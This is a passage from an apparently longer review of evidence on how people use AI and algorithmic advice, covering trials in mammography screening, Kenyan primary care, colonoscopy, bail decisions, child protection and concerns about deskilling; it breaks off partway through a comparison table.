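Professionals can often postpone a decision. A doctor can order another test, and BancaMia's loan committees could send a file back for more information. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether AI advice makes people less willing to withhold judgment.

In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from an AI model that the researchers had chosen because it answered nearly all of these questions wrongly.

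Without AI, and with no money at stake, people withheld between 17% and 44% of their answers, depending on the experiment. With AI they withheld between 1% and 6%. They answered more questions but got fewer right, with the share of correct answers falling from 27.5% to 9.2%, so the advice must have replaced many correct answers they would otherwise have given. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that measured it.

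Three of the experiments also tested small payments. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so answering made sense only if they thought they had at least an even chance of being right. In the first of these, participants with payments asked for advice slightly less often than those without, and their share of correct answers with AI was 17% rather than 10%. But those with AI still withheld only 2% of their answers, compared with 21% among people who had the same payments and no AI. These figures imply an average loss of about 6 cents a question with AI and about 1 cent without it.

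Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in many search engines. Without payments, people withheld 1% of their answers, compared with 35% without AI. With payments, they withheld 7%, compared with 39% without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reliance on the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the advice was wrong. This doesn't follow, because the participants didn't know it was wrong and the researchers never told them which model it came from. Someone whose chatbot usually gets such facts right has reason to trust a similar one, and would be less likely to need to answer "I don't know". Confidence that would be reasonable with a good model looks absurd here because the researchers picked a bad one. The experiments show that people failed to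 detect bad advice, but they can't show how far people should have trusted it given what they knew.

The design also cannot show whether AI advice does more harm than good, because it left out the cases in which the advice would have helped. When the researchers tried some stronger models on the same questions, the models often answered correctly, except on the hardest question. Participants advised by one of those models would probably have scored higher than people without AI. Nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

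These participants tended to accept advice, while the radiologists and recruiters gave it too little weight. This may be partly because the radiologists and recruiters were professionals who had formed their own judgements, whereas these participants were judging the colour of a cartoon turtle, about which few people have a firm opinion. This is only a guess, because the studies also used very different tasks and kinds of advice. Measuring only how often people follow a machine would not show the difference, because people who follow it 80% of the time could be rejecting its best advice and accepting its worst.

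The film experiments also suggest another explanation for the result of the BancaMia trial, in which committees that saw a credit score left fewer files undecided. The score may simply have made them feel they knew enough to decide. The extra decisions probably did little harm, since bad loans didn't clearly change.

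## What have decision aids delivered in routine medical care?

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment read old images, so their mistakes harmed nobody. Trials on current patients can also measure how long the work takes and whether patients recover. A tool may do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Breast screening in Sweden

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because a single reader misses more cancers. Many countries are short of radiologists, and the vast majority of mammograms show no cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could pick out the images that needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading.

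*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a commercial AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read each image before turning on the system's marks for suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for more tests, except for obvious false alarms.

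In a breast cancer screening trial, the AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 109,692 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Nearly all of the saving came from dropping second readings. A radiologist still looked at every image, so this was not selective automation, in which the machine clears some women by itself. The 44% is a reduction in readings, not minutes, and the time saved would be smaller if checking the AI's marks made each reading slower.

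Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 without it (5.0 per 1,000). False alarms hardly changed, with 772 with AI and 765 without it. But finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. A better measure is the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. These tend to be more aggressive.

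The trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), gives 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That 12% difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. However, the trial did show what it was designed to show, that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

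These rates work out at about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some will have been dangerous tumours caught early, and others may never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. This suggests real early detection, but in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

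One possible reason AI helped here, but didn't improve average accuracy in the chest X-ray experiment, is that a mark on a mammogram is easy to use. The radiologist can look at the marked spot again, whereas radiologists in the X-ray experiment had to work out how far a probability should change their own estimate. MASAI's radiologists also had time to learn. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists came to trust the system more as they saw the results of follow-up tests, but the increase could also be due to chance. The trial tested the sorting and the marks together, so it can't show which of them increased detection.

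The radiologists made the final decision about whom to recall for tests, and they recalled only 39% of the 655 women whom the system put at the highest risk. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110, though a few of those women may have had a cancer that the radiologists dismissed.

MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced, but results from elsewhere are similar. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites two studies without random assignment. In one, detection rose by 17% and the reading workload fell by 34%. In the other, detection rose by 18%.

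### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. One of its clinicians told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would normally have sent home. A tool called AI Consult prompted her to look again, and a specialist confirmed that the child needed treatment.

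AI Consult uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024. Whenever the clinician finishes a part of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model checks it and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow means advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge but does not have to follow.

Two studies tested the tool in 2025. The first, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. Penda and OpenAI carried it out, with funding from OpenAI. The second, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), was a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers. The two papers have only three authors in common.

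| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Pressure to act on warnings | Coaching and rankings after the first month | None added |
| Median visit, with and without AI | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 minutes in both groups |
| Reviewers' verdict on the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more likely |
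| Patients, with and without AI | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better after eight days | Treatment failed in 2.2% and 2.0% within 14 days |

Neither difference in patients' health was statistically significant.

Errors were common, so the reductions are larger than they may sound. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and a treatment error in about 57% and 49%. But the reviewers saw only the written notes, and two reviewers of the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping, especially as the largest drop (32%) was in history-taking errors. The same doubt applies to Agweyu and colleagues' results, because their panel also judged the notes.

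Some of the slips were real. In the first study, the software also ran for clinicians who couldn't see its output. One of them treated a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who later died. The software had raised several red warnings to examine the heart and lungs more closely.

### Why a good warning may change little

The tool had a much smaller effect in its first month, when diagnostic errors were 6% lower with it and treatment errors 4% lower, and both differences could be due to chance. At first, clinicians who could see the red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as those who couldn't, in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then sent experienced colleagues to coach the clinicians who had the tool, and showed each one how often they left a warning unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% for these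 clinicians and stayed at about 40% for the others.

Korom and colleagues conclude that active rollout was essential. The timing is consistent with that, but Penda had also improved the software during that first month, when slow computers often delayed the warnings until the clinician had moved on. No group got the faster software without the coaching, so the study can't separate their effects.

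Agweyu and colleagues' trial added no incentives to follow the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of its red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully and 57% partly, and ignored 23%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. This looks like automation neglect, and a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily fix it, since most of the warnings were already sound.

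In this trial, treatment failed slightly more often with AI in the raw figures, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The direction probably changed because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. The adjusted estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more, so a modest benefit is possible and a large one is unlikely.

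Whatever the clinician does, few primary-care patients get worse, which leaves little room for a tool to show a benefit. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, but detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000. The trial also began in the same network four days after the earlier rollout ended. Some clinicians in the control group had presumably used the tool before, and anything they had learned from it would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

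Patients' reports can also be a misleading measure of care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Perhaps the first group were satisfied because they got the pills they expected. A tool that prevents needless prescriptions could therefore improve care but look worse on this measure.

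Visits with the tool were about a quarter longer in the first study, mostly when it flagged several concerns, and very slightly longer in the second. The tool cost about four US cents a patient to run. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents a patient, which would more than cover the running cost but may not cover the cost of building and maintaining the system.

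### More polyps in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the video and highlights possible growths as they appear. The usual measure of a colonoscopy's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Sánchez describes two randomised trials with large gains in adenoma detection. The detection rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in the first trial, which had 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the second, which had 1,058. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were under a centimetre across, and neither trial followed patients to see who developed cancer.

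The gains look weaker in organised screening programmes that offer a colonoscopy to people whose stool test found blood. These patients are more likely to have advanced adenomas, the kind most closely linked to later cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses two randomised trials in this group, one of them in an Italian screening programme with more than 1,000 patients. In both, doctors using AI found more small growths but not a greater number of advanced adenomas.

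Puig and Pellisé suggest a ceiling effect. Doctors who already find most advanced adenomas leave few for the software to find, and doctors who know they are in a trial may search more carefully even without it. The choice of measure also matters, because a three-millimetre adenoma counts as much towards the detection rate as a dangerous one. Software that is good at spotting tiny growths can therefore raise the rate a great deal without preventing many cancers.

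Finding more small adenomas can also lead to more colonoscopies, because patients who have had one may need follow-up. Simulations suggest that widespread use of the software could substantially increase the number of follow-up colonoscopies, with an uncertain effect on cancer. In 2025 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommended the software only weakly. Some evidence also suggests that once doctors are used to the software, they find fewer adenomas without it than they did before.

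The doctor always decides what to remove, and can check a highlighted spot in seconds. Sánchez thinks this may explain why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor can't easily tell when to accept the AI's answer. In a trial on written cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez's explanation is only a hypothesis, and the Penda results fit it imperfectly, since clinicians there made better-rated diagnoses with a language model's help.

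### Saving work and catching slips

MASAI had the clearest gain in efficiency, which came from reassigning work. The programme dropped the second reading for the images least likely to need one, and this saving did not depend on each radiologist accepting the AI's advice. At Penda and in colonoscopy, the software added a check to work that people were already doing in full. Such a check can catch slips, but it saves no labour and works only if the clinician responds.

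Some tools speed up care by passing on information sooner. Sánchez cites a trial at four stroke centres where software checked brain scans for a blocked artery and alerted the team. Treatment to remove the clot began about 11 minutes earlier. The trial had only 243 treated patients, too few to show whether patients recovered better with the software.

A tool can also perform badly in routine use for a long time without anyone noticing. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of possible sepsis, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff saw one patient at a time, so they were poorly placed to notice these error rates, as with the hospital algorithm that predicted costs. Leaving the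 final decision to staff did not protect the patients whose sepsis the model missed.

Only one of the tools that Sánchez reviews made the decision itself. It screened people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist checking the result. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

### Did anyone ask about control?

MASAI's main reports cover cancers, recalls and readings, but not how much control radiologists or women felt they had. Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening opted out of the trial, but that is weak evidence of approval because taking part was the default. Surveys suggest that some women would object to the way MASAI used AI. According to *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, British women of screening age were more willing to let AI assist a radiologist or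 replace one of two readers than to let it sort the images. Most of the Serbian women surveyed for that paper wanted radiologists to read mammograms without AI.

Agweyu and colleagues asked 826 patients how satisfied they were and found no difference between the groups. But patients didn't know whether their clinician had the tool and never saw its screen, so their answers provide little evidence about control.

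All 36 clinicians who answered Korom and colleagues' survey thought the tool improved their care. They were 63% of the clinicians who had it, and the survey covered quality and satisfaction but not control. Agweyu and colleagues cite a separate study, *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, in which clinical officers felt that the tool preserved their autonomy. That study's usage records run from February to October 2024, when AI Consult gave advice only if the clinician clicked a button. The version in the 2025 studies checked every visit automatically, and in the first of those studies Penda also ranked clinicians by how often they left the tool's warnings unresolved.

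## What happens when officials and managers may overrule the machine?

The clinicians at Penda Health could ignore any of the warnings on their screens. Judges, recruiters and social workers usually have the same freedom to overrule a machine, and several studies have measured how they use it in real decisions.

As with broken-leg cases, overrides help on average only when the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden, assuming that all errors are equally serious. Suppose a machine is right in 880 of 1,000 cases, and a person overrides 100 of its recommendations, 70 of which were right. The person fixes 30 errors and introduces 70, so the number of correct decisions falls to 840.

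This person is quite good at finding the machine's errors. Someone who overrode 100 cases at random would have found about 12 errors, and this person found two and a half times as many. But if the machine's usual error rate is $e$, a person breaks even only by choosing cases where it errs $0.5/e$ times as often as usual. With an error rate of 12%, that is just over four times as often. If the machine were wrong 30% of the time, the same skill at spotting errors would have been more than enough.

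But one error is often worse than the other. If a missed harm is $C$ times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act whenever the chance of harm is above $1/(1+C)$. A social worker who thinks that leaving an abused child at home is nine times as bad as investigating a safe family should therefore override advice not to investigate whenever the chance of abuse is above 10%. Most of those overrides would prove unnecessary, but the worker would still be right to make them. So a count of mistaken overrides doesn't show whether discretion does harm unless the researcher also knows how the decision-maker weighs the two errors.

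### Sixty-two bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. For each case, the judge received a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant would miss court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

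Some judges may have overruled the algorithm only because they wanted to jail fewer people, or more, than its designers did. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again (together called misconduct). A judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency ranks defendants in the same order, so the two misconduct rates would be equal. Any difference between the rates comes from the judge ranking defendants better or worse than the algorithm does.

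Some of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, which is the selective labels problem again. The researchers could work around it because the court assigned judges by shift, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant faced. Each judge's low-scoring defendants therefore posed about the same average risk, but some judges released more of them than others. Suppose judges who released 80% of this group saw misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who released 90% saw it in 13%. Extending a straight line through these two points to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group. The researchers repeated this for many score cut-offs. The method assumes that the line continues in the same direction, but many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so it didn't have to extend far.

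On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have done by choosing at random, though the margin of error on that figure is wide. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people whom judges released, but it would have been only about 14.7% if they had released everyone. They seem to have jailed people who were, on average, less risky than those they let go. (Releasing everyone would still have led to more missed dates and arrests in total, because more people would have been free.)

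The law allowed the judges to consider only misconduct, but they might have cared about other things, so Angelova and colleagues checked some of the likely ones. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, because those who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

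### What the better judges did

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They didn't override it significantly more or less often than their colleagues, and they had similar experience and political affiliations. The only clear difference in background was that they were less likely to be former police officers.

The better and weaker judges treated the facts the algorithm used, such as age and prior arrests, in almost the same way. They differed in how they used everything else in the report, such as the defendant's address or signs of mental illness. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges were more likely to require conditions such as drug treatment. In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave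 more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges said they gave more to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances.

The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

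The estimates for individual judges were imprecise, so the researchers counted a judge as better than the algorithm if the probability of doing worse was below 90%. The better group therefore probably includes some judges who didn't beat it. The 10% figure is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. But the differences between judges weren't only luck, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

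Other officials besides judges have discretion that affects bail. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system, mostly in Virginia, where pretrial officers interview defendants in jail and calculate their scores. A defendant who works 20 hours a week counts as employed, and one officer saw no reason to exclude work that the defendant hadn't declared for tax. Some officers suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined the interview, to avoid having to arrange it. Those defendants got no score, which a judge might take as a sign that they had refused to cooperate. Comparing judges' decisions with the recorded scores therefore attributes all these human choices to the machine.

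### Recommendations as cover

A risk score is a prediction, whereas a recommendation to release someone also involves a choice about how much risk to accept. Most courts introduce the two together, which makes their effects hard to separate. But in Kentucky, judges already knew whether each defendant's risk was low, moderate or high when a June 2011 law added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

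*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the new policy made no recommendation. Just before the policy took effect, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). The policy increased such decisions by about 50%.

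Part of that increase may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% rise in lenient decisions to the recommendation alone, among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on minor charges with no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognized as low risk without being given a risk level.

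Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a mistake less costly to the judge. Suppose a judge sets money bail whenever

$$p\,C > D,$$

where $p$ is the chance of misconduct, $C$ is what the judge stands to suffer if a released defendant misbehaves, and $D$ is what the judge sees as the cost of keeping someone in jail. If $C = 10$ and $D = 2$, the judge sets bail for anyone with a risk above 20%. If the judge can now point to the legislature's recommendation and $C$ falls to 5, the cut-off rises to 40%. A defendant with a 30% risk now goes home, although nobody has changed their mind about the risk.

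This kind of cover matters because a judge who wants to avoid blame has a reason to be too harsh. McKay points out that people can see when a released defendant fails to appear, but can't see that a jailed defendant would have turned up.

The rise in lenient decisions in Kentucky fits this explanation, but it would also fit others. Judges may have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* describes a related possibility, in which people treat a recommendation as the default and are reluctant to depart from it. These explanations have different implications for judges' agency. If fear of the headlines had been leading judges to jail people they considered safe, the recommendation gave them more freedom to act on their own reasons. But if they were deferring to the legislature, they lost some of their real authority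 to it.

Recommendations can also shield officials from blame for harsh decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm's advice changed from release to detain. Albright also cites a study of the US immigration authorities, whose release rate fell by half after their software stopped recommending release, although the software's risk predictions changed at the same time.

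### Sentencing and hiring

Bail judges in that city had one legal aim, but sentencing judges may have several, and can consider how blameworthy an offender is as well as how likely that person is to reoffend. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges could see a risk score, and Albright cites their work as evidence that decision-makers may respond to a score differently depending on the defendant's age. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, so youth tends to raise the score, but many judges also consider a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime. A judge who gives the 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the score alone would justify may understand the risk, but the decision would count as a mistake in a study that measured only reoffending.

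Such departures help explain why risk scores have had less effect than their supporters hoped. Simulations like the New York bail study suggested that courts could jail far fewer people. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that such reductions have rarely happened, and that researchers, including Stevenson and Doleac, largely blame differences in how closely judges follow the scores.

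Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in a court, which should give clearer evidence of what the scores do. But as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, the trial covered only one judge. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city differed so much that a result for one judge is weak evidence about another.

For hiring, the best-known evidence comes from a 2018 paper by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, who studied managers with access to job-test results. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers who overrode the test's recommendations often ended up with worse hires. If managers usually overrode the test because they had noticed something useful in an interview, one would expect their hires to be better. A manager may also override it for reasons that have little to do with the job, such as liking a candidate who shares the manager's interests.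 The employer then gets a worse employee, and a better applicant doesn't get the job.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Discretion looks better in child protection. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, social workers have to decide quickly whether to investigate. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began showing its hotline workers a score from 1 to 20 based on government records about the family. For the highest scores the default is to investigate, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to.

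For a time, a technical fault made certain database searches wrongly return zeros, which led to wrong scores in some cases. Fogliato and colleagues used the fault to test whether workers simply did what the score suggested. After workers began using the tool, their decisions moved closer to its scores, but they were less likely to follow a wrong score. They were especially good at catching families whose score was too low. They went along with the tool a little too readily when disagreeing required a supervisor's approval, though even then they overrode it appropriately in most cases.

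The workers could do this without knowing about the fault. They had heard the call and could look up much of the history that the tool was supposed to summarise, so a low score for a family with a long record of trouble would have looked odd. The study shows that workers kept using their own judgement, but because many of the errors were mild, it provides less evidence about how they would handle a badly broken tool.

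Two studies differ on whether the tool changed racial gaps. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change after it was introduced, but found that the gaps were much smaller than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used referrals from 2010 to 2019 and found that the tool narrowed the gaps. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child, and this gap fell by 3.3 points. The gap in how often children were removed from their homes within three months fell by 1.7 points, or nearly half.

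The improvement that Rittenhouse and colleagues found was mostly among families with the highest scores, for whom the rule makes investigation the default regardless of race. It may therefore have come partly from limiting workers' discretion. Together, the two studies suggest that the workers and the algorithm each corrected some of the other's unevenness. However, Rittenhouse's colleagues Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan lead a research programme on tools of this kind. Their study also compares the county before and after the change, so something else that happened around 2016 could have contributed to the improvement.

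### Fewer injured children in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to discuss new reports and decide which families to visit. For a random set of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and had no information about the new allegation. The teams could ignore the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

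The researchers tracked later hospital visits for the 4,681 children in the trial. Injury admissions were 21% lower when the team had access to the score, at about 13 per 100 children compared with about 17. That difference was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which was just significant (p = 0.046). All six kinds of visit were less frequent, which is reassuring, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. An earlier draft by Grimon and Mills put the reduction in injury admissions at 29%.

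Teams that saw the score seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They didn't carry out more investigations overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, those whose team had seen the score later had fewer hospital visits related to harm, which suggests that these teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

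One possible reason is that the children at highest risk may not be the ones a visit would help most. Suppose one child has a 40% chance of harm, but a social worker already sees the family every week, so another visit would only lower it to 38%. A second child has a 15% chance of harm, which a visit would lower to 5%. Visiting the second child reduces risk by five times as much, but a ranking by risk would put the first child ahead. Many of the high-scoring children in Colorado did already have open cases or recent investigations.

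When teams had the score, they were more likely to mention siblings and custody in their notes, and to distinguish new events from earlier ones. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool saved workers from piecing together the family's history, so they could focus more on the current report. Almost all the benefits came in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

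Legal and practical obstacles ruled out testing the algorithm alone. Using a simulation, Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done by itself. That would be synergy, but the evidence is less direct than the comparison between teams with and without the score, which comes straight from the random assignment.

A second trial also found benefits. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) gave supervisors in Northampton County a risk score for some of 4,752 referred children. The supervisors arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no sign that racial gaps widened. The score seems to have helped because supervisors acted on it, whereas the Colorado score helped without moving high-scoring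 children up the queue.

### Why discretion helps some offices and harms others

The most likely reason for the contrast between bail and child protection is that the child protection model lacked more of the important information. The Colorado workers knew what the caller had just alleged, which may be the most important fact in the case, but the model did not include it. The bail judges had much less to add. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which was held by video link and generally lasted under five minutes. Some judges still outperformed the algorithm by using the few extra facts in the report, but most used those facts badly.

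Feedback probably explains less than one might expect. Before Allegheny introduced its tool, hotline workers never learned what happened to the families they had assessed, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, and there is no sign that this changed. Even so, the workers caught faulty scores. Bail judges do hear about some outcomes, but these are likely to mislead them, because a violent crime by someone on release is hard to forget and no one tells judges which people in jail would have caused no trouble. To learn when their overrides work, judges would need someone to track the results, as Meehl proposed for clinicians.

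Incentives also differ. A judge who releases the wrong person may have to take the blame alone. In Colorado the whole team had to agree, so members had to give each other reasons and could share the blame for a mistake. Grimon and Mills think working in groups may have contributed to the tool's success, but they didn't compare groups with individuals.

How well discretion appears to work also depends on the outcome measured. Angelova and colleagues scored judges on misconduct, which the algorithm was built to predict. That was fair because the law gave the judges no other aim. Grimon and Mills used hospital visits, which their algorithm didn't predict. If they had scored the teams on how well they identified children who would later enter foster care, the teams would probably have looked as bad as most of the bail judges, because the teams gave high-scoring children no priority.

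## Does relying on machine advice wear down expertise?

The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught faulty scores because they could judge a family's history for themselves. Someone who relies on a tool for years may lose that ability, and someone who learns the job with the tool may never acquire it. Bainbridge raised this worry about industrial automation in 1983. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

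The worry combines three claims. Experts may lose a skill they once had. Novices may never gain it, which Natali and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, call "upskilling inhibition". Or people may keep the skill but pay less attention when the machine is off, because they are used to its help. Researchers can't distinguish these with a simple test, because people who have used a machine do worse without it in all three cases. But the remedies differ, since a doctor who has forgotten a skill needs practice, one who never learned it needs training, and one who has stopped concentrating can start again immediately.

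A randomized trial could test whether using an AI aid makes doctors worse at working without it. Some doctors would use the aid for a year while others never had it, and both groups would be tested unaided before and after. To find out why any decline occurred, the final test would need two versions, one presented as ordinary work and one announced in advance with a bonus for accuracy. If the doctors who had used the aid fell behind the others only on the ordinary version, the cause would be inattention. If they fell behind even when they were trying hard, and caught up only after weeks of practice, they would have lost skill. Trainees would need a separate trial, in which half learned with the aid and half without it, and then all worked unaided.

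Existing studies cover only parts of this design. As Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, records of AI use can't fill the gap because they show what people produce with the machine, not what they could do alone.

### Colonoscopy in Poland, Norway and Japan

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy. In most randomised trials, doctors found more adenomas with AI. Three later studies examined how doctors perform when the AI is off.

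Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

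Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre in Japan for three years. They matched more than 4,700 procedures so that the patients in the AI and non-AI groups were similar. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes the results.

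| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 earlier colonoscopies | 6 with over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies and 7 with 100 to 1,000 | Strong and weak detectors, with no beginners |
| When they worked unaided | On AI-free days, soon after AI arrived | After the clinics had removed the AI | Throughout three years of working with and without AI |
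| What counted as success | Finding at least one adenoma | Finding at least one polyp of 5 mm or more | Finding at least one adenoma |
| Unaided success, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% (experienced), 31.9% and 36.3% (less experienced) | Rose for strong detectors, no significant change for weak ones |
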